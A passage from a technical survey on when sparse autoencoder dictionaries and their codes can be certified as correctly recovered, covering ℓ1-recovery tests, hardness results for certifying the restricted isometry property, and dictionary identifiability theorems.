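The gains are largest when the matrix is almost square. For the 204 × 1,024 matrix, which has nearly the same proportions as the SAE, the test certifies four atoms and coherence certifies two. The test certifies two atoms for the 51 × 256 matrix, so the number doubled when both dimensions grew fourfold. If that trend continues, the test would certify about eight atoms for a random dictionary of the SAE's size.

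The computation took about 20 minutes on one processor core for the 204 × 1,024 matrix and nearly four hours for the 921 × 1,024 matrix. Running the α₁ test on an SAE's dictionary would therefore take a lot of computing but be feasible.

### Why the test cannot reach 40 atoms

Iouditski and Nemirovski prove that if a dictionary has at least 32 times as many atoms as dimensions, αₖ can be below 1/2 only when k is less than 2√(2d). For d = 768, the result applies to dictionaries with at least 24,576 atoms and limits k to about 78, so it does not rule out 40 active atoms.

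The argument behind the Welch bound gives a lower ceiling and also applies to 4,096 atoms. The paper does not include this calculation, which needs little more than the definition of the test. Suppose the test passes for some k ≥ 2, and let M = YᵀD, which has rank at most d. In each column of I − M, the k largest absolute values add up to less than 1/2. If the diagonal entry is t, the absolute values of any k − 1 other entries add up to less than 1/2 − |t|. Dividing the column of M by its diagonal entry, 1 − t, leaves a 1 on the diagonal, and the absolute values of any k − 1 other entries still add up to less than 1/2.

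If any k − 1 entries add up to so little, the squares of all K − 1 off-diagonal entries in the column can't add up to much either. An inequality from the paper limits their sum to (K − 1)/(4(k − 1)²) when K is much larger than d. The relation between diagonal, rank and squared entries then gives

K ≤ d (1 + (K − 1) / (4(k − 1)²)), and therefore k < 1 + 1/(2w)

where w is the Welch bound. With w = 0.0325, the test can certify at most 16 atoms. The cheaper test using α₁ has a ceiling of 15, by the same reasoning. These are almost the same limits as for coherence on an ideal dictionary. The linear programme can get more out of an imperfect dictionary than coherence can, but no 768 × 4,096 dictionary will pass it for 40 atoms.

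Basis pursuit may still recover sparse codes when the dictionary fails the test. If the RIP holds for vectors with up to 100 non-zero entries and δ = 0.25, basis pursuit recovers all 50-atom codes. Iouditski and Nemirovski show that their test is then guaranteed to certify recovery only for codes with up to ten atoms. In general, the test certifies at least roughly the square root of the number of atoms that the RIP guarantees. They describe this gap as what is given up for a fast test, and did not know whether another fast test could narrow it.

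### Non-negative codes

A ReLU encoder produces only non-negative codes, so a guarantee for an SAE need not cover negative coefficients. *Verifiable conditions of ℓ1-recovery for sparse signals with sign restrictions* (Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski, 2009) adapts the test to this case. Juditsky's name is also spelled Iouditski.

If z and z′ are two non-negative codes for the same activation, their difference h = z − z′ cannot be positive outside the support of z. The exact condition therefore applies only to h with no positive entries outside the support. For each such h, the sum of the entries on the support must be less than the sum of the absolute values of the entries off the support.

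In the plane, basis pursuit fails on fewer codes when the coefficients must be non-negative. Without a sign restriction, it can fail on combinations of a₁ and a₃. For example, −a₁ + √2 a₃ equals a₂, and using a₂ alone gives a sparser code with a smaller ℓ₁ norm. With non-negative coefficients, basis pursuit recovers every combination of a₁ and a₃, and every combination of a₂ and a₃. Only combinations of a₁ and a₂ still fail, because replacing part of them with a₃ reduces the ℓ₁ norm.

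The exact condition is again hard to check. The computable version by Juditsky and colleagues treats positive and negative entries of I − YᵀD separately and adds one more vector to the certificate. It has a similar error bound under noise. In their experiments with 256 atoms, it certified recovery of up to 27 active atoms for Gaussian matrices with 242 dimensions, compared with 22 or 23 for the original test. With 128 dimensions, it certified no more than the original test. The largest computations took over seven hours on one core, for matrices far smaller than an SAE's dictionary.

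The published ceiling for this test, 2√(2d) + 1, applies at d = 768 only to dictionaries with more than about 12,600 atoms. For the 768 × 4,096 dictionary, the rank argument gives a ceiling of 31 atoms, which is still less than 40. This is roughly double the previous ceiling because the certificate only has to keep the sums of k − 1 entries below 1 instead of 1/2.

Juditsky and colleagues also give an example in which the test certifies far fewer atoms than ℓ₁ minimisation can recover. They build each atom from the sines and cosines of a point on a circle, at frequencies 0 to p, so the dictionary has 2p + 1 dimensions. With non-negative coefficients, ℓ₁ minimisation exactly recovers every code of up to p atoms. But if the dictionary has more than about 12.6p atoms, the test certifies recovery only for codes of at most two atoms. With p = 383 and 5,000 atoms, the dictionary has 767 dimensions,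 and ℓ₁ minimisation recovers codes of up to 383 atoms, while the test certifies at most two.

That guarantee assumes there is no noise, though. Neighbouring atoms in this dictionary have an inner product of about 0.96, so a small amount of noise is enough to make a recovery method mistake one for another. A test that rejects this dictionary for larger codes may be too strict about exact recovery, but the dictionary would still be a poor choice for noisy activations.

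### Semidefinite relaxation

Alexandre d'Aspremont and Laurent El Ghaoui proposed a different upper bound on γ̂ₖ in 2008. Computing γ̂ₖ exactly means choosing two vectors, h and u, together to maximise their inner product. The vector h must satisfy Dh = 0 and have an ℓ₁ norm of at most 1, while u selects k entries of h and their signs.

The method, as Juditsky and colleagues describe it, replaces the products of these entries with three matrices, U for uuᵀ, P for uhᵀ and X for hhᵀ. The inner product of u and h becomes the sum of P's diagonal entries. The original limits on u and h become simple limits on the matrices, such as that the absolute values in X add up to at most 1 and that DXDᵀ = 0. Matrices that come from actual vectors u and h would also have rank one, but this condition is the difficult part, so the method drops it and requires only that U, P and X together form a positive semidefinite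 matrix, one that never gives a negative value when multiplied by the same vector on both sides.

The relaxed problem includes every candidate solution of the exact one, so its maximum is at least γ̂ₖ. A maximum below 1/2 certifies recovery. Standard methods for semidefinite programming can solve the problem, but the matrices are K × K, so large dictionaries require a lot of computation. Juditsky and colleagues extended the method to sign restrictions and found tighter limits on X. Iouditski and Nemirovski considered the semidefinite bound essentially different from their own and left open which is stronger.

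### Bounds on single coefficients

A bound on the total error is not ideal for someone who wants to know which atoms are active. Tang and Nehorai (2011), in *Verifiable and Computable Performance Analysis of Sparsity Recovery*, instead bound the error of the worst single coefficient. They define

ω(s) = the minimum of ‖Dh‖ / ‖h‖∞ over all non-zero h with ‖h‖₁ ≤ s‖h‖∞

where ‖h‖∞ is the largest absolute value in h. If h is the error of basis pursuit on a k-sparse code, at least half of its ℓ₁ norm lies on k entries, so ‖h‖₁ is at most 2k‖h‖∞. As before, ‖Dh‖ is at most 2ε. Together these give

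‖ẑ − z‖∞ ≤ 2ε / ω(2k)

The bound identifies the support if every active coefficient is more than twice as large.

To compute ω, Tang and Nehorai start with a guess for 1/ω. They use it to limit the ℓ₁ norm of h, and maximise each entry of h in turn, with ‖Dh‖ at most 1. The largest result replaces the guess. They prove that this procedure converges to the right value from any starting point. Each round solves K convex problems. Checking whether ω is positive takes only K linear programmes, and Tang and Nehorai report that their implementation is orders of magnitude faster than the earlier linear and semidefinite tests. However, the test covers the same range as the α₁ test, so its limit for the SAE is also 15 atoms.

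In the plane with k = 1, ω is 0.29 and each coefficient is accurate to within 6.8ε. The activation (1, 0.9) lies 0.07 from a multiple of a₃, so taking ε = 0.07 gives an error bound of 0.48. If the true code has one atom and the noise is no larger than 0.07, that atom must be a₃, because its coefficient of about 1.34 is more than twice the bound. If the true code is a₁ + 0.9 a₂, which has two atoms, the theorem does not apply, and the user cannot detect this from the calculation.

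Juditsky and Nemirovski (2010), in *Accuracy guarantees for ℓ1-recovery*, split the noise e into Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per dimension and a structured remainder, which can be any vector of length at most ρ. Their estimator limits the inner products of x − Dz with K test vectors instead of limiting the length of x − Dz. The test vectors are chosen by solving a further set of convex programmes to make the error bound small.

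Even if the test vectors are just the atoms divided by 1 + μ, every coefficient of a k-sparse code is accurate, with probability at least 1 − p, to within

2(ρ + σ√(2 ln(K/p))) / (1 − (2k − 1)μ)

For K = 4,096 and p = 0.01, the Gaussian part adds 5.1σ to the bracket. Its typical length in 768 dimensions is 27.7σ, so a worst-case bound would overstate its effect more than fivefold. The structured part, which would include the predictable errors that Engels and colleagues measured, still counts at its full length ρ.

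### Tests for a single support

The tests so far cover every combination of k atoms. A user with one activation and one code may only want to know about one combination S, which is much easier to check.

A dual certificate for a code z with support S is a vector y in activation space with two properties. Its inner product with each atom in S is 1 if the coefficient is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its inner product with every other atom lies strictly between −1 and 1. Now let z′ be another code for the same activation, so that Dz′ = Dz. Then

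‖z′‖₁ ≥ yᵀDz′ = yᵀDz = ‖z‖₁

and the two sides can be equal only if z′ uses no atom outside S. If the atoms in S are linearly independent, z is therefore the only code with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. Iouditski and Nemirovski use such vectors to derive their exact condition. For a single code, one linear programme finds y if it exists. For non-negative codes, the inner products with the other atoms only need to be below 1.

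Joel Tropp's exact recovery condition, from 2004, covers all coefficients and signs on S at once. For each atom outside S, one computes the weighted sum of atoms in S that comes closest to it. If the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1 for every outside atom, both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every code on S when there is no noise. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects only atoms in S because the residual's inner product with an outside atom is a sum, with the same weights, of its inner products with the atoms in S. Since the absolute values of those weights add up to less than 1, the outside atom's inner product can't be the largest in absolute value.

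These tests take little enough computation to run on an SAE with 40 active atoms, and the ceilings above do not apply to them. A simple calculation suggests that in a random 768 × 4,096 dictionary, more than 90% of random 40-atom supports with positive coefficients have a dual certificate. Tropp's condition would fail for nearly all of these supports because it has to allow for the worst possible signs. With 40 atoms, the absolute weights for a typical outside atom add up to about 1.2, above the condition's limit of 1.

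A dual certificate proves only that an ℓ₁ solver, given an activation made from the code z, would return z. The network may have made that activation from a different code. In the plane, the code √2 a₃ has the certificate y = (0.71, 0.71), whose inner product is 1 with a₃ and 0.71 with each of the other atoms. The code a₁ + a₂ gives the same activation but has no certificate, because y would have to be (1, 1), whose inner product with a₃ is 1.41, which exceeds the limit of 1. If a₁ and a₂ were the active features, only the wrong code would pass the test.

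This is true beyond the example. Whenever a solver minimises the ℓ₁ norm exactly, linear programming theory guarantees that some vector y meets these requirements, except that some of the other inner products may equal 1 or −1. The solver's output therefore nearly always has a certificate, whether or not it matches the network's features. Tropp's condition has the same limitation, because it depends only on the dictionary and the support under test. To learn about the true support, a user would have to apply either test to that support, which is unknown.

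## Proofs that the strongest guarantees cannot be checked efficiently (2011 to 2021)

The computable tests from around 2010 work for at most about √d active atoms, although large random dictionaries satisfy the RIP for many more. In *On the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2011), Pascal Koiran and Anastasios Zouzias gave the first evidence that no fast test can close this gap, but they relied on unproven assumptions about how hard it is to find dense parts of a graph.

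A year later, two groups independently proved a hardness result without such assumptions. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) and *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given matrix satisfies the RIP of order k (for all vectors with at most k non-zero entries) with a given constant δ. If an algorithm could always answer this question in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input's size, P would equal NP, which few computer scientists believe.

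### From cliques to the RIP

Such proofs translate a problem already proven hard into the new one, so that any fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one. Tillmann and Pfetsch start from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph (a set of points with edges between some of them) contains q points that all have edges to each other. They build a matrix with one column per edge and one top row per point. Each column has a 1 in the rows of its edge's two endpoints and zeros in the other top rows. They add q(q − 1)/2 − q − 1 rows of very large numbers below these to keep columns independent wherever possible.

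For q = 5 there are four extra rows. A clique of five points has ten edges, and the ten matching columns have non-zero entries in only nine rows (five top rows and the four extra rows), so they must be linearly dependent. Any other ten edges touch at least six points, so their columns have non-zero entries in at least ten rows, and the large numbers make them independent. Fewer than ten columns are always independent. The spark, the size of the smallest dependent set of columns, is therefore ten if the graph has a clique of five and larger if it does not. A fast way to compute the spark would therefore solve the clique problem quickly too.

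The step from spark to RIP is shorter. Bandeira and colleagues take a d × K matrix Ψ of integers with absolute value at most P and divide it by a number C ≥ P√(dK) to get Φ. This matrix never lengthens a vector, so it satisfies the RIP's upper bound. If some k columns are linearly dependent, Φ maps a nonzero k-sparse vector to zero, so the RIP of order k fails for every δ below 1.

Now suppose that every set of k columns is independent. The inner products of the k columns of Ψ form a k × k matrix of whole numbers with a positive determinant, so the determinant is at least 1. It is also the product of the k eigenvalues, none of which exceeds kdP². The smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least 1/(kdP²)^(k−1), and for every k-sparse v

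‖Φv‖² ≥ ‖v‖² / (C²(kdP²)^(k−1))

The RIP then holds if δ is 1 minus the fraction on the right. Testing the RIP for this one value of δ reveals whether any k columns are dependent.

That δ is far too close to 1 to be useful. For a 768 × 4,096 matrix with entries of 0, 1 and −1 and k = 40, it is about 10⁻¹⁸² below 1, and the bound on the distance between two 20-atom codes would be about 10⁹¹ε. The proof does not show how hard it is to check the RIP at δ = 0.5, where a certificate would be useful.

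Tillmann and Pfetsch also prove that computing γ̂ₖ, the exact constant in the null space condition, is NP-hard, and that deciding whether the RIP of order k holds for some δ below 1 is coNP-complete. A failure always has a short proof, namely a nonzero sparse vector that the matrix maps to zero. But some matrices with the property probably have no short proof of it, because otherwise NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists also doubt.

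### Telling very good matrices from very bad ones

A user who does not need the exact δ could settle for a test that separates very good dictionaries from very bad ones. Natarajan and Wu (2014), in *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property*, give evidence that even this is hard. In one example of their result, the good matrices change the length of every k-sparse vector by at most 10 per cent, while the bad ones change the length of some vector with only k/10 non-zero entries by more than 90 per cent. They prove that, for some k, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two kinds apart if P differs from NP and a further conjecture is true. The same holds for any other constants in place of 10 per cent and the factor of ten.

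The conjecture is the small-set expansion hypothesis. The expansion of a set of points in a graph is the share of their edges that lead out of the set. According to the hypothesis, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some small set has expansion near 0 from graphs in which every small set has expansion near 1.

Natarajan and Wu construct a matrix M from the graph. If a vector v is 1 on a set of points and 0 elsewhere, ‖Mv‖²/‖v‖² equals the set's expansion. A small set with an expansion of 0.01 therefore gives a sparse vector that M shrinks to a tenth of its length. The converse is harder to prove because a sparse vector can have entries other than 0 and 1. They prove that if M reduces the squared length of a vector with k non-zero entries to a fraction λ, then some set of at most k points has an expansion of at most √((2 − λ)λ). For λ = 0.5 this bound is 0.87, so the set's expansion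 cannot be close to 1. The standard bound of this type, √(2λ), would be 1, which no set's expansion exceeds anyway.

Weed (2018), in *Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, proves that for every δ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish matrices that satisfy the RIP of order k with constant δ from matrices that fail it even with k divided by one fixed factor and δ multiplied by another. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore distinguish them if P differs from NP, which is a weaker assumption than Natarajan and Wu's. However, Weed's two factors exceed 1 but may be close to it, while Natarajan and Wu can make their gap as wide as they like.

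Weed starts from a logic puzzle. Each clause lists up to three true-or-false variables, and exactly one of them must be true. It is NP-hard to tell puzzles with a perfect solution from puzzles in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Weed encodes the clauses in a matrix that shrinks certain vectors more if the puzzle has a perfect solution. With n variables, the matrix in the main construction has 3n columns and the relevant vector has 2n non-zero entries, or two-thirds of the total. An SAE that uses 40 of 4,096 atoms is far sparser, so the hard cases do not resemble its dictionary.

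### Random dictionaries and hidden cliques

Worst-case proofs may depend on such contrived matrices. *Average-case hardness of RIP certification* (Wang, Berthet and Plan, 2016) instead studies random matrices, with a weaker requirement on the certifier. It must never accept a matrix that lacks the RIP, but it only has to accept at least two thirds of random matrices. Computing the coherence gives a fast certifier of this kind when d is at least about k² log(K)/δ². Random matrices already satisfy the RIP when d is about k log(K)/δ². For d between these two values, a search over all supports would work, but it takes far too long.

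The evidence that no fast certifier exists comes from a problem about random graphs. A coin toss for each pair of n points decides whether to draw an edge between them. The largest clique, or set of points that are all joined to each other, then has roughly 2 log₂ n points, which is about 40 for a million points. Suppose someone secretly picks q points and draws all the edges between them. If q is well above 2√n, the clique can be detected by computing the largest eigenvalue of a table with 1 for each pair with an edge and −1 for each pair without one. This eigenvalue is about 2√n for a random graph and at least q − 1 for a graph with the added clique. If q grows more slowly than √n, say as n^0.4, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for detecting the clique, and many researchers believe that none exists.

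Koiran and Zouzias (2012), in *Hidden Cliques and the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property*, turn these graphs into dictionaries. Each point becomes a unit-length atom, and two atoms have an inner product of 0.3/√n if their points share an edge and −0.3/√n otherwise. For a random graph, the positive and negative inner products largely cancel. On a clique they are all positive, so a vector with q equal entries on the clique gains a fraction 0.3(q − 1)/√n in squared length. Anyone who could estimate RIP constants to within a fixed factor could therefore detect the clique. But since q is much smaller than √n, the gain shrinks towards zero as n grows. Koiran and Zouzias acknowledge that a fast test might still separate very small RIP constants from constants above 0.1.

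Wang and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that it is hard to detect a hidden group with unusually many edges, even if it isn't a complete clique. They build a random matrix from the graph, drawing each entry from one half of a chosen distribution if the corresponding pair has an edge and from the other half otherwise. A purely random graph produces an ordinary random matrix, while a hidden dense group produces one that lacks the RIP, so a certifier would detect the group. Under this assumption, for any α below 1, no polynomial-time certifier works throughout the range where d is well above k^(1+α) log(K)/δ². Coherence is enough at α = 1, so fast certifiers can improve on it very little. In these hard cases δ again shrinks as the matrices grow, whereas ℓ₁ minimisation only needs δ₂ₖ to stay below 0.707.

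### The running time between √d and d

Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020), in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, cover every fixed δ between 0 and 1 and estimate how long certification takes. For a Gaussian matrix and an RIP order k between √d and d/log K, the running time is about

K^(k²/d)

up to powers of log K in the exponent. Near k = √d this is close to polynomial, and near the upper end it is exponential in d. Doubling k quadruples the exponent.

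An algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias achieves this running time. It uses the fact that for unit-length atoms and any m from 2 to k

δₖ ≤ δₘ (k − 1)/(m − 1)

For m = 2 this is the coherence bound, because δ₂ equals μ. The proof applies the RIP of order m to every set of m atoms within a support of k atoms. Adding these inequalities counts each atom (k − 1)/(m − 1) times as often as each pair, which gives the factor in the bound.

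The algorithm computes δₘ exactly by checking every set of m atoms, then multiplies by the factor. A larger m never gives a worse bound, but the number of sets to check grows quickly. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has 8.4 million pairs, 11 billion triples and 12 trillion sets of four. For random matrices, certifying order k requires m to be about k²/d, ignoring logarithms. With m = √d, the algorithm certifies orders up to about d^(3/4).

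Ding and colleagues argue that no algorithm is much faster by comparing two kinds of random matrix. One is purely Gaussian. For the other, they choose a hidden k-sparse vector and remove most of each row's component along it, so the matrix maps that vector almost to zero and the RIP fails. A certifier accepts nearly all matrices of the first kind and almost none of the second, so it can distinguish the two kinds. Ding and colleagues prove that no polynomial in the matrix entries can distinguish them reliably unless its degree is at least of order k²/d.

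Extending the result from polynomials to all algorithms requires a conjecture that, for natural problems of this type, if polynomials up to degree D fail, so does every algorithm that runs in time about K^D. This agrees with the best known algorithms for hidden cliques and several other problems. However, the conjecture has no precise general statement, and the formal version that Ding and colleagues cite doesn't quite cover their matrices. A proof is unlikely soon because it would imply that P differs from NP.

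The same argument applies to certificates that don't use the RIP. Suppose a test certifies that some method recovers every k-sparse code to within Bε, for a fixed number B. If two such codes differ by h, the point halfway between their activations is ‖Dh‖/2 from each. Given that point as input, the method must return an output within B‖Dh‖/2 of both codes, so ‖h‖ ≤ B‖Dh‖. Since h can be any 2k-sparse vector, the dictionary cannot map any such vector almost to zero. The test must therefore reject matrices that do, even when the vector is well hidden. If it also accepts most Gaussian matrices, it solves the problem that Ding and colleagues consider hard. The √d barrier thus seems to apply to any fast proof of noise-tolerant recovery for all supports of a random dictionary.

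### What a user can still check

These results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the matrix, and they have little bearing on an SAE with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. The RIP theorem guarantees that ℓ₁ minimisation recovers all 40-atom codes when δ₈₀ is below 0.707. In 768 dimensions, the inner-product matrix of 80 random unit vectors typically has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.7. An ordinary set of 80 atoms therefore has a constant of about 0.7, and the worst sets exceed the threshold. Because a random dictionary of this size does not meet the theorem's condition, even an unlimited search could not certify it. The hardness of certification becomes the obstacle only in larger dimensions.

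A trained dictionary may fail to meet the RIP condition for a simpler reason. If two of its atoms are less than 45 degrees apart, their inner product is above 0.707, which makes δ₂ₖ too large for the RIP guarantee at every k. Computing the coherence reveals any such pair. Even without the guarantee, ℓ₁ minimisation may still recover most codes that occur in practice.

Even if certifying a family of matrices is hard in general, someone may still find a proof for one member. Koiran and Zouzias describe a construction by Jean Bourgain and colleagues that provably satisfies the RIP at sparsity levels slightly beyond √d, up to order d^(1/2+c) for an unspecified small constant c. That proof uses special structure that an SAE's dictionary lacks, though training may give the dictionary other regularities that a proof could use. Ding and colleagues rely heavily on Gaussian entries and don't expect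 their lower bound to extend easily to other random matrices, so it doesn't establish whether trained dictionaries are hard to certify.

Small k also remains within reach of the existing tests, and for very small k a computer can check every support.

The most practical option is to give up the guarantee for all supports and check only those that occur in the data. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096, but a sample of a million activations contains at most a million supports. For each one, a computer can quickly find the smallest eigenvalue of a 40 × 40 matrix, which bounds how much noise can distort the coefficients if that support is correct. Some recent work on SAEs restricts its condition to observed supports. To rule out confusing two supports, a user must check their combined atoms, but a million supports form about 500 billion pairs, so the user would have to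 check a sample. The observed supports also come from the SAE's own codes, so the check misses any true support that the encoder never produces.

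## Recovering the dictionary as well (2006 to 2019)

Every guarantee so far assumes that the correct dictionary is known. SAE users don't have it, because they learn the atoms from the same activations the atoms are supposed to explain. Researchers in dictionary learning study when a collection of sparse sums determines both the atoms and the codes, and whether an algorithm can find them in reasonable time.

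### Why the codes have to be sparse

Take any invertible K × K matrix M. Since

Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

the dictionary DM with the codes M⁻¹z reproduces every activation exactly as well as D with the codes z. Without some assumption about the codes, no amount of data can favour D. Sparsity excludes most choices of M, because M⁻¹z usually has many more non-zero entries than z. But some changes leave that number the same, such as reordering the atoms, reversing an atom's sign along with its coefficients, or lengthening an atom while shrinking its coefficients.

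A dictionary is identifiable from a set of activations if any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces them with k-sparse codes has the same atoms, up to order, sign and scale. Requiring atoms to have unit length fixes the scale. A ReLU SAE also fixes the sign, because its codes are non-negative and a reversed atom would need negative coefficients.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that if an invertible matrix turns every k-sparse code into another k-sparse code, for some k below K, the matrix can only reorder and rescale the entries. So if every k-sparse code occurred in the data, a dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions would always be identifiable. Real data contain only some of these codes, and SAE dictionaries have more atoms than dimensions, so the theorems have to specify which codes are enough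 to identify the dictionary.

### Uniqueness without noise

*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) gave early conditions under which the activations determine the dictionary. D must have a spark above 2k, so that no two k-sparse codes give the same activation. The data must also include at least k + 1 activations on every possible support, with coefficients in no special relation to each other. Any k + 1 activations on one support then lie in a k-dimensional space, while k + 1 activations that don't all share a support span k + 1 dimensions, so the activations can be grouped by support. The spaces for all supports that contain a given atom have only that atom's line in common.

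Let T = K!/(k!(K − k)!) be the number of possible supports. The theorem requires (k + 1)T activations, which is about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 atoms with 40 active. It also assumes that the competing dictionary and its codes satisfy the same conditions, so it doesn't rule out alternatives that violate them.

Hillar and Sommer removed the conditions on the competing dictionary. The case of one active atom shows how. Suppose each of the K atoms occurs alone in at least one activation, and another dictionary of K atoms also explains each activation with a single atom. Every true atom is then parallel to some atom of the other dictionary. No two true atoms are parallel to each other, so no two can be parallel to the same atom. The K true atoms therefore match all K atoms of the other dictionary, one to one.

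For larger k, suppose the data contain kT activations on each support S, with any k of them linearly independent. The other dictionary has only T possible supports, so at least k of these activations must share a support S′ in that dictionary. Those k activations span the same space as the atoms in S, and they also lie in the span of the atoms in S′. Both spaces have k dimensions, so they are equal. Hillar and Sommer then compare overlapping supports to match spaces of k − 1 dimensions, then k − 2, and so on down to single atoms.

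This needs kT² activations, but the same codes work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. If the dictionary is fixed before the coefficients are drawn at random, k + 1 activations per support are enough with probability one.

Hillar and Sommer also describe a case where the learned atoms look meaningless even though the codes are right. Researchers used a random matrix to compress small image patches to half as many dimensions, then trained a dictionary on the result. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the striped patterns that sparse coding usually finds in images. How interpretable the atoms look is therefore an unreliable test of a dictionary.

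*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports a proof that a TopK SAE with exactly sparse codes and no reconstruction error has a spark above 2k. This makes the codes unique for that dictionary, but ruling out other dictionaries also requires sufficiently varied data.

### Uniqueness under noise

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended these results to noisy activations and to data in which only some supports occur. They choose a collection of supports, each with k atoms, that satisfies four conditions:

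- Every atom belongs to the same number r of supports in the collection.
- The supports that contain a given atom have no other atom in common.
- The atoms in any two of the supports, taken together, are linearly independent.
- Each support has more than (k − 1)T activations, any k of which have linearly independent codes.

Suppose another dictionary D′ has K atoms and k-sparse codes z′ such that D′z′ lies within ε of Dz for every activation. If ε is small enough, every true atom lies within Cε of a rescaled atom of D′, where C depends on D, the supports and the codes. If the noise in each activation has length at most η and the learned dictionary fits each activation to within η, then ε = 2η.

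Suppose each of the three atoms in the plane occurs alone once, with a coefficient of 1. Then C is 1 and ε must be below 0.38. Any three-atom dictionary that fits within this limit, using one atom per activation, has an atom within ε of each true one. The limit can't be higher, because an atom halfway between a₁ and a₃ lies exactly 0.38 from each and could replace both.

The proof uses the same pigeonhole argument as before, except that the matched spaces are only nearly equal. If the spaces meet at small angles, a slight tilt can move their intersection a long way, which increases C. C also grows when some k activations with the same support are nearly linearly dependent. This is hard to avoid when so many activations share a support, so the error bound can be vacuous even if all the conditions hold.

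If the noise allows it, the codes are also close to the true ones. The sum of the absolute errors in a code is at most

ε(1 + C‖z‖₁) / (L − Cε)

where L is positive exactly when D satisfies the spark condition. It is the smallest factor by which D can shrink a 2k-sparse vector, divided by √(2k).

### How many supports and activations

The collection of supports can be small. If the K atoms are arranged in a circle, the K runs of k neighbouring atoms satisfy the first two conditions. For 4,096 atoms with k = 64, a square grid reduces the number of supports to 128, one for each row and column, because each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column.

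Each support still needs more than (k − 1)T activations, because each activation could have any of T supports in the other dictionary. The circle therefore needs K(k − 1)T + K activations in total. For k = 2 and six atoms, this is 96, compared with 450 for Hillar and Sommer's deterministic theorem. With 4,096 atoms, the total rises to about 34 billion.

These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer activations may be enough. In simulations with small collections of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the probability of success quickly approached 1 when the sample reached a small fraction of the theoretical number. They also showed that a polynomial number of activations is enough if k stays fixed, or if the competing codes use only polynomially many supports.

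The assumption that every activation has at most k active atoms can be partly relaxed if there are more activations per support. The same guarantees then cover any dictionary and codes that minimise the total number of non-zero entries while fitting every activation within η. This objective is closer to that of an SAE with a sparsity penalty, although an SAE minimises average error and may fit some activations badly.

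### A failed spark condition or a wrong number of atoms

The theorem can guarantee recovery of a dictionary that violates the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar take five perpendicular atoms a₁ to a₅ and a sixth atom v = a₁ + a₃ + a₅, which for simplicity is not scaled to length one. The activation a₁ + a₃ equals v − a₅, so it has two codes with two atoms each. But suppose the atoms are arranged in a circle in the order a₁ to a₅, then v, and the supports are the pairs of neighbours. No two supports together contain all four atoms in this relation, so the data determine all six atoms. Knowing the atoms is still not enough to tell which code is right for the activation a₁ + a₃.

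If the learned dictionary has K′ atoms and K′ is larger than K, the theorem guarantees the recovery of at least

K − (r − 1)(K′ − K)

true atoms, provided that K′(r − 1) is less than Kr. The number of activations per support must then be based on K′. In the grid, r is 2, so each extra atom reduces the guarantee by one, and a dictionary with 100 extra atoms contains at least 3,996 of the 4,096 true ones. In the circle with k = 40, r is 40 and each extra atom costs 39 true ones, so the guarantee disappears at 106 extra atoms. A dictionary with fewer than K atoms can't fit all the activations within ε at all.

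### Using the theorem as a certificate

A user can also apply the theorem with the learned dictionary in place of D. If the learned atoms and codes satisfy the conditions, every other sparse explanation of the same activations must be close to the learned one. The true dictionary and its codes are one such explanation if the codes are also k-sparse and fit each activation within η. Passing this check would show that most or all of the learned atoms are correct, given an upper limit on the number of true atoms.

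Garfinkle and Hillar describe this kind of check as effective but not efficient. The certificate exists in principle, but nobody could compute it for an SAE. Testing the spark condition is NP-hard, and computing C takes exponentially many steps unless r is fixed. A user with 40 active atoms would also need far more activations than are available.

Garfinkle and Hillar also prove that almost every choice of dictionary and coefficients satisfies their conditions, given enough activations on suitable supports and at least 2k dimensions. A random dictionary is therefore identifiable with probability one. However, the result doesn't guarantee a minimum level of noise that the dictionary can tolerate, so the tolerable level may be too small to matter.

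### Finding a square dictionary

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, an algorithm still has to find it. Common methods start with a guess for D, compute the codes, use them to refit D, and repeat. If the first guess is far from the true dictionary, the codes will be inaccurate and the method may converge to the wrong one.

In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave what was, to their knowledge, the first efficient algorithm that provably recovers the dictionary. It requires noiseless data and an invertible dictionary (K = d). It also assumes that each atom is active independently with the same probability, and that its coefficients are random and equally likely to be positive or negative.

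Spielman and colleagues put p activations side by side in a matrix X and the codes in a matrix Z, so that X = DZ. Each row of Z lists one atom's coefficients across all p activations. Since D is invertible, the rows of X span the same space as the rows of Z. With high probability, the rows of Z are also the sparsest vectors in that space. Any two of them are mostly non-zero in different places, so combining them gives a vector with more non-zero entries than either. Spielman and colleagues prove that order d log d activations are enough for this. Fewer are not enough when each activation has only a few active atoms, because every atom must appear at least once.

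To find the rows, the algorithm takes an activation r, or the sum of two activations, and solves the linear programme

minimise ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to wᵀr = 1

The constraint excludes the solution w = 0. If one atom has a clearly larger coefficient in r than the others, the result is usually a multiple of that atom's row in Z. The algorithm repeats this for many choices of r and keeps the d sparsest independent results.

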